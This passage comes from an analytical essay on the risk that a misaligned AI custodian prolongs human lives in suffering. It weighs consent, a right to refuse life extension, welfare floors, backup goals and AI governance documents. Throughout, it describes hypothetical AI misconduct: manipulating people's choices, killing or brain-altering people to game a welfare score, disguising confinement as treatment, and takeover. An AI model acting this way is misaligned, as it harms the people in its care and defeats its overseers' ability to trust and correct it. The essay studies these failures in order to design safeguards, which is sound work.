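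One can estimate s roughly by multiplying the chances that people survive misalignment, that the AI then extends their lives, and that those long lives are worse than death. If the chance of survival is one half and the other two are one in ten each, s is 0.5%. With k at 100 and bad lives lasting 1,400 years, the highest tolerable p is then 65%. If all three chances are one half, s is 12.5% and the highest tolerable p is 7%. Both sets of guesses are defensible, and many experts' estimates of the risk fall between the two limits.

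The lower set seems more reasonable, because a misaligned AI would need a fairly unusual motive to keep the same people alive for centuries without caring how they feel. But the three parts may not be independent. An AI that spares people because it cares about them a little is more likely both to extend their lives and to treat them well, which would make s smaller. A vengeful ruler would extend his enemies' lives to make them suffer. The 0.5% figure shows that the 10% used in the earlier tables could easily be twenty times too high, though it should not be treated as a forecast. Anyone who relies on the lowest limits in those tables has to defend the 10%.

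### Who may accept the risk

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" even though developing superintelligence would affect everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

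He also doubts that people's real preferences resemble the ones in the model. Häggström expects that an average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would take for a chance to reach the age of 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. An enthusiast could answer that these people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström regards acting on that answer as a kind of paternalism he can't support when everyone might die as a result.

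Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make this decision. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. The leaders might also feel that competition left them no choice. Their own values for s and k would then determine what happens to everyone else.

A majority vote would be fairer, but it would leave a problem specific to long bad lives. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 50%, s is 10%, and bad lives would last 1,400 years. Under the extended formula, people should vote for the launch if they put k below about 9.4 and against it if they put k higher. If the launch won, the majority would expose the minority to the outcome they most wanted to avoid, and some of that minority might have been content with an ordinary lifespan.

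Consent to surgery also covers one operation at a time, and a patient who regrets it can usually refuse the next. A vote to launch superintelligence could commit people to centuries of whatever followed, and those who voted yes might have no way to withdraw their consent.

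## Safeguards and the errors they risk

The simplest safeguard is a protected right to refuse further life extension, whatever the AI or anyone else thinks of the decision. If people had this right, stopping ageing would not by itself prolong their suffering much, so they would have less to fear from a vote for superintelligence.

A right to refuse life extension doesn't require people to prove that their lives are bad, so it works even if the AI has a poor idea of welfare. But the AI has to obey a refusal and must not manipulate the choice, so the right, like conditions on cryonic revival, gives the least protection against the custodians people fear most. A custodian that wants to keep people alive could wear down their wish to refuse, and one that wants to save resources could talk them into refusing. Banning all influence on the decision would also stop the AI from telling a depressed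 patient about a cure. Hospitals and courts can have someone with no stake in the decision ask people what they want, but an AI in control of everything might leave nobody independent to do so.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes a rule for a minor version of this problem. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 revision about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can help the user reconsider, but it must leave the decision to them even if it expects them to change their mind. Under the same rule, an AI could not keep someone alive against their will because it expected them to be glad in fifty years. It also could not end someone's life because it expected them to ask for that later.

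Stopping rejuvenation and asking for a quick death need different rules. A person who stops treatment starts to age again and has decades to change their mind, so the AI can honour that refusal at once with little risk. Someone in agony may need to die sooner, but nobody can reverse a quick death if the wish for it was temporary.

### A request made during depression

Clara, a hypothetical patient, is 150 years old and has a young, healthy body. During a severe but treatable depression, she asks the AI that provides her rejuvenation treatment to end her life. Depression can make recovery seem impossible even when it is likely, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Clara's request may therefore be a poor guide to what she will want in a year. But she could also be one of the few people whose depression doesn't respond to treatment.

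The following figures are invented. Of 100 people in Clara's position, 90 recover after a year of treatment and ten never do. All of them could live another 1,400 years.

| The AI's rule | People who die early | Total bad years | Total good years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always honour the request at once | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Never honour it | 0 | about 14,100 | about 126,000 |
| Honour it after two years of treatment, if the person keeps asking | 10 | 110 | about 126,000 |

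Honouring every request at once deprives 90 people of a very long life they would have been glad to have, while refusing them all traps the other ten. The waiting rule gives as many good years as permanent refusal, with less than 1% of the bad ones. It is also better than honouring every request at once, unless one bad year outweighs more than about 1,100 good ones.

The waiting rule depends on the AI actually treating people and ending the wait. A dishonest AI could describe confinement as treatment, or restart the two-year wait whenever Clara had a good day. Even an honest one would make ten people suffer for two more years, so it should offer them relief during the wait, including sedation if they want it.

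An AI should not set the length of the wait by calculating expected welfare. If one bad year cancels one good year, holding someone for another year is worthwhile when their chance of recovering that year, multiplied by the good years that would follow, is more than one. That chance must be above 2.5% for someone with 40 years ahead of them, but only above 0.07% for an ageless person with 1,400 years. If the ageless person's chance of recovery were 0.1% a year, the AI would therefore keep them alive against their will. They would suffer for 583 years on average and have a 58% chance of recovering before death. Because this calculation makes it easier to justify overriding people the longer they can live, the wait would need a fixed limit that the AI can't recalculate.

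Canada's assisted-dying law has some of the same safeguards. Since 2021 it has allowed some people who are not close to death to ask for help to die. Two independent practitioners must assess the patient, normally over at least 90 days, and agree that the patient has seriously considered the available ways to relieve their suffering, though the patient doesn't have to try them. The patient must sign a written request before a witness and consent again immediately before dying.

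Clara would still not qualify, because the law requires an advanced and irreversible decline in capabilities, which her treatment prevents. In 2024 Parliament also postponed eligibility until March 2027 for people whose only condition is a mental illness. The second practitioner's assessment would be the hardest safeguard to reproduce, because two assessments by the same AI, or by copies of it, would not be independent.

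### A minimum standard of welfare

Young children can't use a right to refuse, and neither can captives if an AI has removed their wish to die. A welfare floor could protect them by making the AI's survival term reward a year of life only if the person's welfare is above some minimum. This safeguard assumes that the AI can measure welfare, and it can go wrong even if the measurements are perfect.

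An AI that has to keep a group's average quality weight at 0.7 or higher can do so by killing the people who are worst off. If three people have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.53, and killing the third person raises it to 0.75. Giving each person a separate floor prevents this. But if the AI loses points for every year someone spends below the floor, it can still stop the losses by letting that person die. If it may not let them die, it can alter their brain until they score above the floor. Leighton and Veldran include versions of both dangers in their table of suffering risks: the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life by a misaligned AI, and an AI with flawed values that optimises for something other than suffering and neglects or causes suffering as a result.

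*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Whether or not that is fair to them, an AI that maximised total welfare would have a reason to replace people with happier minds. A welfare floor would give it less reason to do so, because it would gain nothing by raising welfare above the minimum.

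The floor would be safer as a duty to each person than as part of a score. The AI would have to offer relief to anyone below the floor, and could not end their life or alter their mind without their consent. It could then no longer improve its results by getting rid of the people it had failed to help, though someone would still have to decide for young children.

### Leaving survival out

Developers who don't trust an AI to pursue human welfare could also leave human survival out of its goals and have it do medical research only when people ask. OpenAI treats a broader goal similarly. In a March 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models are meant to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users within set limits. OpenAI's reason is that it doesn't want to decide for everyone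 what is good for society, but the policy would also make an AI less likely to keep people alive for its own ends.

This safeguard assumes that people stay in control. If they lose control, an AI with no interest in human survival has one less reason to spare them. Greenblatt thinks even a tiny motive to spare people would probably be enough to save them from dying as a by-product of industrial expansion, so an AI built without one could kill people in a takeover they would otherwise have survived.

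Whether that is a good trade depends on how the survivors would live. Suppose a survival term saves people who would otherwise die, and most of them get dull lives in which each year is worth 0.3 of a good one. The rest, a share b, get equally long lives that are worse than death, in which each year cancels k good ones. The survival term then does more good than harm if b is less than 0.3/(0.3 + k). This threshold is 23% if k is 1 and 0.3% if k is 100. Two developers with the same expectations about the AI could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to include the term.

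A rule against killing people might be a good compromise, since it would forbid the AI to boil the oceans without requiring it to keep anyone alive. But the rule assumes a stable distinction between killing someone and letting them die. If the AI counted every death it could have prevented as a killing, the rule would require it to keep people alive after all. If it counted only direct violence, it could take over all the farmland and let people starve.

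### Designs that fail without great suffering

Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it makes the outcome less bad when people lose control of an AI. He thinks this may be much easier than getting everything right. A good outcome requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe them well and put them into the AI. They may also need to get its decision theory right, meaning how it chooses between actions. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly suggests that a massive increase in suffering could be relatively simple to prevent. That is plausible, but developers still have to know which failures to guard against.

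One of Gloor's proposals is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main one fails a safety test. A custodian's backup goal could be to unlock the doors, give people the means to make their own rejuvenation treatment, and shut down. Gloor points out that people with different values would have to agree on the test, and that the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances. If it didn't take over when it was needed, people would stay trapped. If there were a 1% chance each year of a false alarm that permanently ended everyone's treatment, people would stay ageless for only about 93 years on average. The loss would be much smaller if people could resume treatment without the AI.

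Gloor also proposes testing early research systems on "dummy goals" that are easy to program, pose interesting problems, and lead to a decent outcome if a system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. Even very modest goals can be unsafe. An AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip would have almost all its resources left for other computations, possibly including simulations that contain suffering minds. A goal of keeping at least 1,000 humans alive has the same weakness, because the AI might simulate endless threats to them.

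In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital entry last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI with a complete and correct description of human values is dangerously close to such a design, because reversing the sign of its goal would make it seek the worst possible outcome. A blackmailer could also use the description to find the threats that would work best on the AI.

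Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals, such as making it treat a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it as the worst thing in the world. If its goals were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with harmless paper. He rejects this because the AI would notice that the paper was a threat only because its own goals mentioned it, and would leave the decoy out of its successor's goals. A more natural decoy, such as an unimportant event that would sometimes happen anyway, might last longer. Programmers would have to give this decoy just enough weight for the AI to prevent the event without neglecting everything else.

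Yudkowsky prefers to give an early AI limited tasks and have it avoid any effect on the world that its operators have not approved. Such an AI would never learn a full description of human values, especially not the parts about what is worse than death. If people trained it on labelled examples, they would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". No simple error could then direct the AI towards extreme suffering, because it would not have the information to identify such suffering.

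Yudkowsky's proposal does little to prevent the opposite error, death, and he accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. The proposal also would not prevent every long bad life. A goal that rewards only survival passes his test because reversing it would make the AI kill people rather than torture them. But even if the goal is never reversed, the AI could keep miserable people alive for centuries without having any concept of misery. Yudkowsky expects fates worse than death to be rare among possible outcomes because most simple goals lead an AI merely to kill us, but this is much less reassuring when the goal requires living humans.

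His idea of limited tasks seems more useful here. An AI could design a rejuvenation drug, and people could test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Patients would then not depend on the AI's continued goodwill, and they could stop treatment if they wanted to. Several independent manufacturers would also make it harder for a human ruler to control the supply. This approach assumes that an AI capable of such research would stay within its task, and would probably be slower than letting the AI run everything. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million deaths for each year of delay, though rejuvenation would not prevent all of them.

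### What current governance covers

OpenAI's public documents are mostly about severe harm in general. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks dangerous capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI is also studying several others, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. None of these categories is specifically about suffering.

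OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Centuries of bad life in an AI's custody would clearly be severe and net new, and probably irremediable. But nobody knows how to measure this risk in current models, and its plausibility is disputed, so leaving it out is consistent with the criteria. The framework could still help indirectly, because an AI would probably have to undermine human safeguards before it could hold anyone. OpenAI handles persuasion separately, partly through the Model Spec, although persuasion is the capability that most threatens a right to refuse life extension.

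The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The reported changes cover monitoring, security and alignment safeguards, but not how people would live if those safeguards failed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm to users and others. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An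 AI that did this would not trap anyone, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new guidance.

Mowshowitz welcomes a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. He objects that OpenAI removed guidance about loving humanity, which he thinks it wrongly treated as a matter of style. If an AI system escaped human control, its concern for people could be their main protection. While people remain in control, oversight protects them only if the overseers mean well. This is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that aligning AI with human intentions would not be enough to prevent s-risks.

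Leighton and Veldran blame the neglect of large-scale suffering mainly on values, not technical difficulty. They divide the danger into human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, and consider the last especially overlooked. Their table includes exploiting humans as resources and inflicting suffering to make people obey, but it has no scenario in which an AI prolongs its victims' lives. They want policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally based on compassionate values.

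These recommendations are sensible but very general, and they may be hard to raise where people make decisions about AI. Leighton, in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, asks how anyone can talk about compassion in a security briefing "without getting laughed out of the building". Assessing AI systems is probably the easiest place to start. Developers could test whether a model pressures simulated patients who want to stop treatment, whether it recognises when depression may have caused a request, and whether it reports someone's misery even when that lowers its own score.
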